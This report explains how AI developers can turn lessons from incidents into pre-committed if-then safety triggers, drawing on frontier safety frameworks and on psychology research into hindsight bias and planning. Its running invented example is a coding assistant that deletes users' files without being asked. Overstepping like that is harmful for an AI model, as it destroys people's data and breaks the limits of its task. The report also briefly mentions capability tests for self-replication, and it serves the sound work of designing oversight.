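# Turning Safety Lessons into Pre-Committed Triggers at AI Developers

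## What a pre-committed trigger is

A pre-committed trigger is a rule, written in advance, that requires a named person to take a stated action by a stated time if an observable condition is met. Developers of advanced AI models have published rules of roughly this form since 2023, mostly for dangers that their models did not yet pose. Such a rule can also apply a lesson from something that has already gone wrong. An organisation can also record the lesson more loosely as a resolution, which is a statement of intent that lacks a condition, a deadline or a responsible person.

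An invented case shows the difference. A company releases a new version of its coding assistant. The new version sometimes deletes files that users never asked it to touch, and the company finds out from complaints nine days later. Its review could end with a resolution:

> We will monitor more closely for destructive behaviour after each release.

Or the company could write the same lesson as a trigger:

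> This rule applies for 30 days after any release. If the automatic log check finds unrequested deletions in more than 2 of every 10,000 sessions over 24 hours, the head of deployment (or the duty release manager, as deputy) must either restore the previous version or sign a written reason for keeping the new one within four hours of the alert. If neither has happened by then, the release system restores the previous version automatically. Only the safety committee may change this rule, in writing, and never while an alert is open.

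A full trigger has seven parts. The table shows what the company loses by leaving each one out.

| Part | In the example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Unrequested deletions in the session logs | Staff watch whatever seems relevant, and the next failure may again reach them as complaints |
| Threshold | More than 2 in 10,000 sessions over 24 hours | Everyone can see the number rise, and nobody knows which number calls for action |
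| Action | Restore the previous version | The alert leads to a meeting about what an alert should lead to |
| Time limit | Four hours from the alert | The company can study the problem for another nine days without breaking its rule |
| Decision owner | Head of deployment, with the duty release manager as deputy | Engineers wait for managers while managers wait for engineers |
| Default action | The release system restores the previous version | An owner who is asleep, or reluctant, keeps the faulty version running by doing nothing |
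| Rule for changing the trigger | Safety committee only, in writing, never during an open alert | Someone raises the threshold to 5 on the afternoon the count reaches 3 |

A company that is willing to withdraw a bad release needs little more than the signal. The time limit, the default action and the rule for changing the trigger are needed mainly when withdrawal is expensive and someone senior would rather wait.

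### The test of checkability

This report calls a commitment a trigger, rather than a resolution, if an outsider with the records could tell whether the condition occurred and whether the decision owner acted in time. To check the invented trigger, the outsider would need the session logs, the time of the alert, and either the release history or the signed note. No records could settle whether a company had kept the resolution, because adding one chart to a dashboard and hiring ten analysts would both count as monitoring more closely.

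The Seoul commitments of 2024, described below, include a similar requirement for risk thresholds. A central complaint in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is that it is hard to tell whether developers have kept vague promises.

A trigger can pass the test and still be a bad one. If the company had set its threshold at half of all sessions, an outsider could check compliance, but the rule would protect nobody. If it had set the threshold at a single deletion, the alert would go off whenever the log check wrongly flagged a routine clean-up that a user had requested. That would be a false alarm, meaning that the condition holds but nothing dangerous is happening.

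### Incident reviews and safety frameworks

Triggers at AI developers can come from two kinds of document. The first is the incident review, which software engineers usually call a postmortem. It is a written account of what went wrong, why, and what will change. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from Google's book on keeping large services running, defines a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, the steps people took to contain it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat.

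A blameless postmortem looks for causes in systems and information and does not punish the people involved. Its writers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. A blameless postmortem can still name a decision owner, because blamelessness applies to past conduct and the owner's duty begins only when the condition next occurs.

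Google also advises teams to decide, before any incident, which events call for a postmortem, such as any loss of data or a user-visible outage that passes a set threshold. The review process can therefore start from a simple trigger, but the action items it produces are often less definite. *Postmortem Action Items*, by three Google employees (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), offers pairs of wordings much like the invented pair above. In one pair, "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" becomes an instruction to add an alert for all cases in which the service returns more than 1% errors. The paper recommends that every item be actionable, specific and bounded, where "bounded" means that a reader can tell when the work is finished. It also recommends that every item have an owner, even if that owner's main job is to find somebody better placed to do the work.

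The improved wording supplies a signal and a threshold, but it is still a task and not yet a trigger. The engineer can build the alert and close the item without anyone deciding who must do what when the alert goes off.

The other kind of document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have one. Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger protections. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon.

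### How the if-then form came to AI

METR is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by its policy director (Painter, 2025), traces this form of commitment to work at METR in early 2023, with advice from the researcher Paul Christiano among others. The people involved wanted each developer to specify which abilities it would be unprepared to handle safely today if they appeared in its models.

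Anthropic (2023) gave the first full answer in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and placed its Claude 2 at level 2. A model would count as level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it achieved a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also gives credit for better methods, and also every three months. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin, so that a model could not pass the real danger point between tests.

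The policy also had a procedure for the day a test went off. If the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them before training continued. If they were not, it would pause training and analyse the risk. What came next depended on the analysis:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until that level's containment measures were in place.
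- If the model had already passed the level, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a group including the chief executive would consider deleting them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than testing had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and examine existing uses for serious risks.

Most of the seven parts are here in some form. The 50% score is a signal with a threshold, although the misuse criterion has no number. The pause works as a default action because training stays stopped while people deliberate, so any delay sets the developer back. A Responsible Scaling Officer was to make sure Anthropic carried out the commitments and to report to the board each quarter. Changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing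 bodies. Anthropic also reserved the option to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency.

The weak spot is in the middle of the procedure. Anthropic set no deadline for the analysis and left open who decides that a test was too cautious, which is the one finding that lets training resume without new protections. (The company has since rebuilt the policy around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.0* (2026).)

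A week after the first version took effect, METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own general description of such policies. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits and evaluation correspond to the signal and the threshold, and protections and response correspond to the action. Accountability includes the rule for change, and METR warns against rushed or opaque amendments. Neither the time limit nor the default action has its own component. METR doubted whether anyone could yet build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

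Governments took up the idea quickly. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also from 2023, recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each, and be ready to pause if those protections were missing. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments. Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it would respond if a model reached them, and assign roles and responsibilities. In the extreme, the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all. The Seoul text is best read as a promise to write triggers. It was voluntary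 and left each company to decide the numbers, the deadlines and the people responsible.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, set out the general case in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In an if-then commitment, a term he takes from an earlier paper, a developer promises to have specified protections in place if a model has a specified capability, and to delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare those protections.

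His worked example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if", which he calls a tripwire capability, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are necessary because anyone holding the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

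Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because that would mean letting novices build and release a weapon. Karnofsky therefore describes several substitutes. Researchers could have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless stand-in. They could also have a human expert play the role of a future model, advising volunteers by chat, and turn the transcripts into automated tests. The simplest option, and the most common when he wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model's failure is reassuring but its success proves little. He suggests leaving a buffer by acting when results show that the tripwire is near. These substitutes limit how well the tripwire meets the checkability test, because an outsider can verify a test score and what the developer did about it, but whether the score indicated the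 dangerous ability remains a matter of judgement.

Karnofsky claims two main benefits for such commitments. Companies that adopt them voluntarily test a possible framework for regulation and build consensus around it before any legislature has to act. They also get a roadmap, because a developer that expects to reach the tripwire capability in a given number of years can work out which protections it will need by then and assign staff accordingly. He adds that people can agree on a commitment even if they disagree about timing, because those who think the danger is close expect it to require protections soon, while those who think the danger is remote expect it to require little more than testing.

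### Triggers from forecasts and triggers from incidents

Karnofsky's example starts from a forecast, as do most framework thresholds. METR describes capability thresholds as informed by threat models, which are plausible pathways from an AI system to catastrophic harm. Whoever writes such a trigger imagines the harm, works back to the ability that would make it possible, and looks for a test of that ability. This is the only way to prepare for a disaster that has not happened and would be too severe to learn from afterwards. The drawback is that the signal is a guess about what the danger will look like.

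A trigger written from an incident starts with a real failure, so the company with the coding assistant can check its logs for the number of deletions on the first day and choose a threshold that would have caught them. But it may then fit the rule too closely to that failure. Lunney and colleagues warn that a signal chosen in hindsight helps only if the same fault returns in exactly the same way, and they recommend monitoring a whole class of problems through symptoms that users would notice. The invented trigger therefore counts all unrequested deletions, whatever their cause.

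The two kinds of trigger also suit different risks. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky concedes that risks that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that developers may handle them best by noticing and reacting. A trigger based on an incident falls between anticipating and reacting, because the developer responds to one event by committing in advance to how it will handle the next.

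Anthropic's first policy already linked the two. Anthropic promised that if a model passed a safety level during training before anyone noticed, the company would conduct a detailed post-mortem and then promptly update the policy, for example to require more frequent or more thorough tests. By 2025 Painter had another reason to want such links. Tests that could show that a model was incapable of something dangerous were becoming harder to build, and he suggested that future "ifs" might have to be based on other evidence, such as incident reports or how heavily a company's own staff use a model.

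However, the only deadline in the 2023 clause is "promptly", and no named person is responsible for turning the post-mortem into new policy text. By the definitions used here, the step from review to trigger was itself still a resolution. The evidence that follows concerns how a developer can make that step dependable, so that a finding about one failure becomes a rule with a threshold, an owner and a time limit in the framework that governs the next model.

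## Experiments on hindsight and on if-then plans

To turn a review finding into a trigger, someone has to look back at a failure and decide which signs warned of it, then write down what must happen when those signs return. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on both steps, mostly with students and mostly on topics unrelated to software. The researchers randomly choose who learns the outcome or who makes a plan, so a difference between the groups has only one likely cause. Incident reviews inside a company rarely allow that comparison, because the reviewers already know what went wrong.

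### Knowing the ending

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave 367 students in Israel descriptions of real events, each about 150 words long with four possible endings. The events included the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and cases of patients in therapy. Some students read only the description. For the rest, Fischhoff added a sentence stating how things had ended, with a different ending for each of four groups, so three of the groups got a false one. Everyone then estimated, from the description, how probable each ending had been.

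Students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False endings had the same effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who had read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, and the estimate rose in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was strongest for endings that had seemed improbable.

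The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how much each fact in the description had mattered to the result. These ratings are the most relevant to triggers, because a reviewer looking for warning signs makes the same judgment. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew no ending rated it 4.28, those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11, and those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, presumably because the reverses now looked like the point at which the army learned its lesson. The fact's rated importance depended on which ending the students had read, and Fischhoff had made up the ending for most groups.

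People struggle to set aside their knowledge of an outcome, even when asked to. Fischhoff told 80 other students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still exceeded those of uninformed students by 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8-point gap in the original experiment. Another 94 students tried to guess what uninformed students at other universities had answered, and overshot by 8.7 points. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students predict events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. The students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An engineer who tells a review "I had a bad feeling about that release" may therefore sincerely misremember, so a message sent at the time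 is better evidence.

Fischhoff conceded that some of the shift could be ordinary learning. Somebody who has seen two Gurkha victories in four such wars should raise the estimate after hearing of another. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, applies the same point to courts, where an outcome can be real evidence about how large the risk was beforehand or how well somebody decided. A developer whose model has just deleted users' files has likewise learned something about how often its models do that. But learning doesn't justify the errors of the students who tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff knew the right answer to that question from the uninformed group, and the students missed it in a consistent direction.

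FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations (*d* = 0.60; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The bias has also been found with other tasks and other people, so these two failures are less serious than they would be if Fischhoff's stories were the only evidence. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, list studies that found it in surgeons appraising cases, physicians assessing a diagnosis and nurses evaluating employees. The exact size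 of the effect is uncertain and probably varies with the task.

### One flood, judged before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski's own experiment comes closest to an incident reviewer's situation because it concerns a precaution that somebody decided not to take. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The question was whether the city should pay an operator to staff the bridge through the winter, when no boats used the river. An operator could raise the bridge if ice and debris began to pile up against it and threatened a flood.

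For 25 of the students, the recording was of a planning meeting, and no flood had happened. For the other 51, it was of a trial: the city had decided against an operator, the river had flooded in the first winter, and a bakery was suing for damages. Both versions had the same six witnesses, who gave almost the same testimony, with mixed evidence about the risk. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never reached the height of the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five cases in 40 years.

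Everyone had to apply the same explicit rule, which the American judge Learned Hand formulated for negligence cases. A precaution is due if its cost is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage:

> cost of precaution < probability of accident × damage

The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so under the rule the city should hire an operator if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. Only 24% of the students who judged before the flood thought the chance was that high, but 57% of those who judged afterwards held the city responsible for not hiring an operator.

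The numerical threshold did not help the students because they had to estimate the probability themselves. Framework thresholds of the kind described above could have the same problem. Karnofsky's example, a more than 10% chance that a malicious person succeeds with a model's advice, also requires someone to estimate a probability, and that estimate will depend on what has happened lately. The invented trigger for the coding assistant is less exposed to this problem because a log check counts the deletions.

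Kamin and Rachlinski discuss several weaknesses of their experiment. A trial prompts people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not, and some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to match. The estimates fit this explanation, because among students who wanted an operator or held the city responsible, the average was nearly the same before the flood (16%) and after it (18%). The experiment also cannot show which group was closer to the truth. Perhaps people who have not yet seen a flood underestimate the chance of one, and learning of the flood partly corrected that error. Similarly, a developer that tightens its rules after an incident may be overreacting or may have been too relaxed before, and it needs data from other periods to find out which.

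### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias is the related error of judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out, although the decider could not have known the outcome. If a surgeon recommends an operation that carries a small, well-documented risk of death, the advice is equally good whether or not the patient survives. In five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles with money, together with the results. Although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decider had had, they rated the thinking as better and the decider as more competent when things had gone well.

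The first of those studies had only 20 participants, each of whom saw more than one outcome. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the study online with 692 people, gave different outcomes to different people, and found the bias again. They registered their methods in advance, so their replication is better evidence than the original.

Which decisions a company examines in incident reviews depends on luck. A team that skips a test without causing harm produces no incident, and its managers may even praise its speed. Outcome bias could also make a trigger's decision owner less willing to act. Suppose the head of deployment restores the previous version of the coding assistant within four hours, and engineers later discover that the log check had miscounted. The decision was right given the information available at the time, but colleagues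 may think less of it once they know that a false alarm cost a day of sales. After two such episodes, the head of deployment has a reason to hesitate over the third alert. Baron and Hershey's students rated strangers in written stories, so applying their results to colleagues at a company is an extrapolation, though a natural one. Outcome bias is also part of the case for blameless postmortems.

### Attempts to undo hindsight

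Warnings have not reduced hindsight bias. In the flood experiment, the judge reminded 25 of the 51 students at the trial that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these, 56% held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski also review earlier attempts to reduce the bias, in which researchers told people about it, urged them to try harder, made the task more personally relevant and paid them for unbiased answers, all without success.

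Making people produce alternative outcomes themselves has helped somewhat. Arkes and colleagues (1988) had participants state reasons why another outcome might have occurred, and Davies (1987) had them list facts in support of several outcomes. Both methods reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Kamin and Rachlinski think their own instruction may have failed because it only encouraged students to imagine other outcomes and did not require them to write anything down. They suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write out the alternatives.

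Two of the explanations Fischhoff considers for the bias would account for this difference. People who learn an ending may immediately fit it in with everything else they know about the event, and then struggle to imagine how things could have gone otherwise. Or they may reason backwards, from the ending to the situation before it. He compares this to solving a maze from the end, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. A person who has to write down how the Gurkhas might have won must start from the earlier situation and think through other ways events could have gone.

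The only way to eliminate hindsight bias would be to keep the outcome from the person judging. Courts could in principle have a jury that does not know about the accident decide whether there was negligence, but Kamin and Rachlinski expect enormous practical difficulties. A company can do this more easily by giving an engineer from another team the logs up to the day before the failure and asking what, if anything, looks wrong.

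### What hindsight does to a new trigger

In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff names Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor as a strong influence on his dissertation. Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", and showed how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

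Hindsight therefore makes the warning signs of a failure look clearer to a reviewer than they were. If the signs seem plain, the natural lesson is that somebody should have noticed them and staff must pay more attention, which is a resolution rather than an if-then plan. A reviewer who accepts that the signs were ambiguous has more reason to specify which signal counts, at what level, and who must respond. Fischhoff argued more generally that people use the past to test their rules for anticipating the future, and that if they underestimate how much the past surprised them, they test those rules too leniently and keep them. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his reflection on the original paper, he calls this a form of overconfidence and warns that people who see no surprises in the past may face many in the future.

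When the reviewer does write a trigger, fitting it to signs that look clear in hindsight will make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose the review of the coding assistant finds that three users posted on a support forum about missing files in the week before the complaints arrived. The reviewer proposes restoring the previous version whenever three such posts appear in one week. This rule would have caught the failure, so it has a perfect record, but that record consists of only one case.

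Suppose that such posts precede 80% of real failures but also appear in 10% of ordinary weeks, because people lose files for many reasons. Suppose also that one week in 50 brings a real failure. Over 500 weeks, the rule would catch 8 of the 10 failures and raise false alarms in 49 of the 490 ordinary weeks. Only 8 of its 57 alarms, or 14%, would be real. A reviewer who has studied only the one failure has seen one of the 8 real alarms and none of the 49 false ones.

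Nobody in these experiments wrote triggers, so the argument is an inference from the relevance ratings and arithmetic. The arithmetic would be a problem even without hindsight, since it applies to any rare failure with imperfect warning signs. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a reviewer who now finds a sign unmistakable has little reason to ask how often it occurs when nothing is wrong.

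### How an if-then plan works

Experiments on planning start from the observation that people often fail to do what they sincerely intend to do. In the 1990s the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished two kinds of intention. A goal intention has the form "I intend to reach Z", such as "I intend to exercise more". An implementation intention is a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", such as "if it is seven o'clock on Monday, I will put on my running shoes".

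*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes two processes by which researchers think if-then plans work. The plan keeps the "if" situation ready in the person's mind, which makes it easier to notice. It also links that situation to the "then" action, so that encountering the situation prompts the action without a new decision. Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a consultant's guide to the research, describes an experiment by Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) in which people with an if-then plan responded faster to their chosen cue than people with only a goal. They did so even during a demanding second task, and their performance on that task did not suffer.

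An if-then plan most closely matches a trigger's signal, threshold and action. In both cases, someone decides what to look for and what to do about it before there is any pressure to act. A resolution, by contrast, resembles a goal intention.

### How much planning helps

Estimates of how much if-then plans help have fallen as the evidence has grown. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 review, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on whether people reached their goals. Most of these tests compared people who had a goal and a plan with people who had only a goal, so the figure mostly measures the effect of adding a plan.

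*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) then combined 642 tests. The effect remained positive for thoughts, feelings and behaviour, but the overall average was 0.36, according to a summary by The Behavioral Scientist, and the average for changes in behaviour was only 0.27. The summary also gives two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of successful experiments to reach journals more easily than failed ones. One left the average almost unchanged at 0.35, and a stricter one reduced it to 0.15. The table converts these figures into the percentage of people without a plan whom the average planner would outperform, assuming results in both groups follow a bell curve. If planning made no difference, this would be 50%.

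| Estimate | Tests | *d* | Share of non-planners whom the average planner outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 review | 94 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 2025 review, all outcomes | 642 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 2025 review, behaviour only | 301 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 2025 review, all outcomes, strict correction | 642 | 0.15 | 56% |

Other reviews also point to a modest effect. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an average effect of 0.31. The average fell to 0.18 without a few small studies with unusually large effects, but rose to 0.52 when the reviewers left out studies with a high risk of bias. Effects can also look larger when participants report their own behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites work by Presseau and colleagues on health behaviour, in which planning had effects of 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured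 the behaviour objectively and 0.19 to 0.77 when participants reported it themselves. A company that reports on its own compliance is in the same position as the participants who reported on themselves.

The averages hide large differences between plans, and some of the conditions that make plans work better have counterparts in a company.

- **Form.** Plans in a true if-then form had an effect of 0.43 in the 642 tests, against 0.29 for plans in other forms, according to Chou.
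- **Rehearsal.** Plans that people had rehearsed at least once had an effect of 0.45, against 0.33 for the rest. Participants mostly rehearse by repeating a sentence, but a drill in which the duty release manager actually restores an old version is a plausible equivalent.
- **Difficulty.** In a 1997 study by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter, students with an if-then plan completed 62% of their difficult projects, against 22% for students without one. For easy projects the figures were 84% and 78%.
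- **Authorship.** People did not need to write their own plans. In a trial by Armitage (2009), if-then plans reduced drinking about equally whether participants or experimenters had composed them. A safety committee may therefore be able to write a rule for somebody else to follow.
- **Motivation.** Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects among people who were highly motivated to reach the goal. The 2002 paper *Attaining Personal Goals*, which *Self-regulatory Problems* summarises, found that plans helped more with projects that matched people's own interests and values than with projects they had taken on for external reasons such as social pressure.

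The finding on motivation is the most troubling for AI developers, because an if-then plan helps people do what they already want to do. A developer that adopts a safety trigger mainly to satisfy regulators or reassure customers resembles the students who acted under social pressure, and it will want to follow the rule least when it has the most to lose by doing so.

### Giving up a failing course

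Most planning experiments concern starting or continuing something, but a safety trigger usually requires somebody to stop, often after the company has spent money on the project and defended it in public. Psychologists call the failure to stop in such cases "escalation of commitment". *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) tested whether if-then plans can prevent it.

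In the first study, 183 people at the University of Hamburg took what they believed was a general knowledge test. Each chose one of three strategies for answering, such as seeing one question at a time or three, and justified the choice in writing to the experimenter. Earlier research had shown that this makes people cling to their choice. Some participants then repeated to themselves either a bare goal, "I will only work with the best strategy!", or that goal plus one of two if-then plans. After disappointing feedback, one plan called for switching strategy and the other for thinking about how things had been going.

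All the scores were fake, and everyone's were moderate on the first ten screens. On the next ten, half of the participants saw their scores improve sharply and half saw them collapse. After the second ten, they received a report showing mediocre results on the first ten, along with one button for continuing and another for changing strategy. The table shows how many changed strategy.

| What participants had told themselves | Changed after a recent decline | Changed after a recent improvement |
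|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal, plus a plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal, plus a plan to reflect | 70% | 35% |

The goal alone, which is about as close to a resolution as an experiment could get, had no effect. The plan to switch raised the rate regardless of recent results, while the plan to reflect raised it only for people whose results were getting worse. Each group had only 22 to 24 members, and the main analysis found only borderline evidence that the recent trend affected the reflecting group more, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

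Still, about four in ten of the people who had told themselves to switch did not do so, even though they had made the plan only a few minutes earlier and only a trivia score was at stake. Some may not have felt that the condition applied. Their report put them at the 65th percentile, and the on-screen guide listed the 70th as moderate and the 60th as poor. The plan had no numerical threshold for "disappointing". It also had no default action, so people who did nothing carried on with the old strategy. A trigger that includes a threshold and a default action closes both gaps.

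In the second study, 48 people in New York imagined commuting to a new job, chose between bus, train and car, and justified the choice to their boss. They then learned that they were often late. Each had one of the two plans, and half had to answer within 5.5 seconds. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the plan to switch rated their likelihood of changing transport at 4.5 without time pressure and 6.7 with it. People with the plan to reflect rated it at 4.6 and 4.1, which is not a significant difference. The study is suggestive at best, because people only rated what they would do on an imaginary commute and each condition had 12 people.

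The two plans correspond to a choice in writing triggers, since a rule can require either a rollback or a meeting to consider one. Henderson and colleagues conclude that reflection is more valuable if recent signs are a good guide to the future, and that a simple instruction to act is better if they are not, or if the person will be under strain. Developers are usually under strain during an incident, and a manager who would rather keep a product on sale can usually find some recent sign of improvement, so these findings favour acting first. A rule can still leave room for thought, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did by pausing training and having staff analyse the risk during the pause. *Psychology of Planning* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2025) leaves open the question of which if-then plans best promote "flexible but tenacious goal pursuit".

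The research that Henderson and colleagues review on the causes of escalation is also useful for choosing a decision owner. People cling harder to a failing course if they feel personally responsible for choosing it. The executive who approved a release is therefore a poor choice to decide whether to withdraw it, though in many companies that executive would seem the obvious one. Loss aversion adds to the problem, because people who have already lost money will often risk more to recover it rather than stop and make the loss certain. People also want to finish what they have started, especially as they get closer to the end. A developer that has paid for most of a long training run would have to resist all three tendencies at once.

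### From one person's plan to a company's rule

Nearly all of these experiments concern people acting alone. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* does cite studies in which if-then plans helped groups as well as individuals do what they intended, and Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2021) have reviewed planning by groups. But a group with one shared goal is an easier case than a company whose safety team wants to withdraw a model that its sales team has promised to customers.

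The mechanism does not carry over directly to a company either. An implementation intention works because one person's memory links a situation to an action, but in a company the employee who sees the alert may never have read the rule, and the person who wrote it may have left. Software can do part of the job without relying on anyone's attention, since a log check can detect the condition and a release system can restore the old version. For the parts that people still do, the experiments at most support using a precise signal, a simple action and some practice.

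These experiments provide much less evidence about the parts of a trigger that matter when following it is expensive. The participants in Hamburg were paid eight euros for taking part and lost nothing by changing strategy. Nobody else could order them to continue or rewrite their plan, and they had no committee to persuade that "disappointing" should now mean the 50th percentile. Their plans also had to last only a few minutes. A company that writes a trigger in March may first need it in November, when it has a new head of deployment and its largest customer has built a product on the release that the trigger requires it to withdraw.

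## Field studies of what incident reviews recommend and what gets done

Hospitals and software companies have written incident reviews for decades, and researchers have read hundreds of them to find out what kinds of change reviewers recommend. These studies cover real failures and staff with managers, budgets and other work, which the experiments on hindsight and planning lacked. But researchers can rarely assign organisations at random to review their accidents well or badly, so causes are harder to establish.

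### From timeline to action item

An influential model for the blameless postmortem in software comes from Etsy, an online marketplace. In *Learning from Failure at Etsy* (2012), John Allspaw, one of its engineering leaders, explained why the company let engineers describe their part in an accident without fear of punishment. Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016), in *Debriefing Facilitation Guide*, later set out how to run the meeting, and Google has published what its teams do with the document afterwards. Put together, the two companies' procedures have six steps:

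1. The people closest to the incident draft a timeline from logs, graphs and chat transcripts. A facilitator who had no part in the incident reads it and talks beforehand to those who are most likely to expect blame.
2. Everyone who appears in the timeline meets to correct it and fill the gaps, which takes 35 to 40 minutes of a one-hour meeting. Anyone who thinks of a fix writes it down for later, because the full timeline often makes early ideas pointless.
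3. The group lists what it has learned, including possible fixes, without yet judging them.
4. A few people who know the systems think the list over for about two working days. They then meet to turn the best ideas into specific, measurable tasks with deadlines.
5. At Google, senior engineers check whether the draft goes deep enough into the causes and whether each fix has the right priority.
6. The team shares the document widely within the company and enters each action item in the bug tracker with an owner and a priority from P0 to P3. Lunney and colleagues explain that P0 means a high risk of the same incident recurring if nobody does the work. Any incident that users noticed must lead to at least one P0 or P1 item.

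The facilitator's main job is to ask questions. If an engineer says that a service "was broken", the facilitator asks how the engineer could tell. If someone called the database team after twenty minutes, the facilitator asks what prompted the call then. The guide recommends asking "how" rather than "why", because people who have to explain themselves tend to get defensive or oversimplify.

The answers are useful for writing a trigger. An engineer who can say which error rate prompted a call for help has named a signal and a rough threshold. The reviewers should check that answer against the logs, because hindsight bias can distort memory.

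### Blame and disclosure

Reviewers withhold blame because they need information that only the people involved can give. According to Allspaw, when a company punishes or shames an engineer for an accident, other engineers learn to keep quiet about details, and managers lose touch with how people do the work. Faults that someone could have pointed out then stay in place until they cause another accident. An engineer who feels safe can explain why a harmful action seemed sensible at the time, which matters because it will probably seem just as sensible to the next engineer in the same position.

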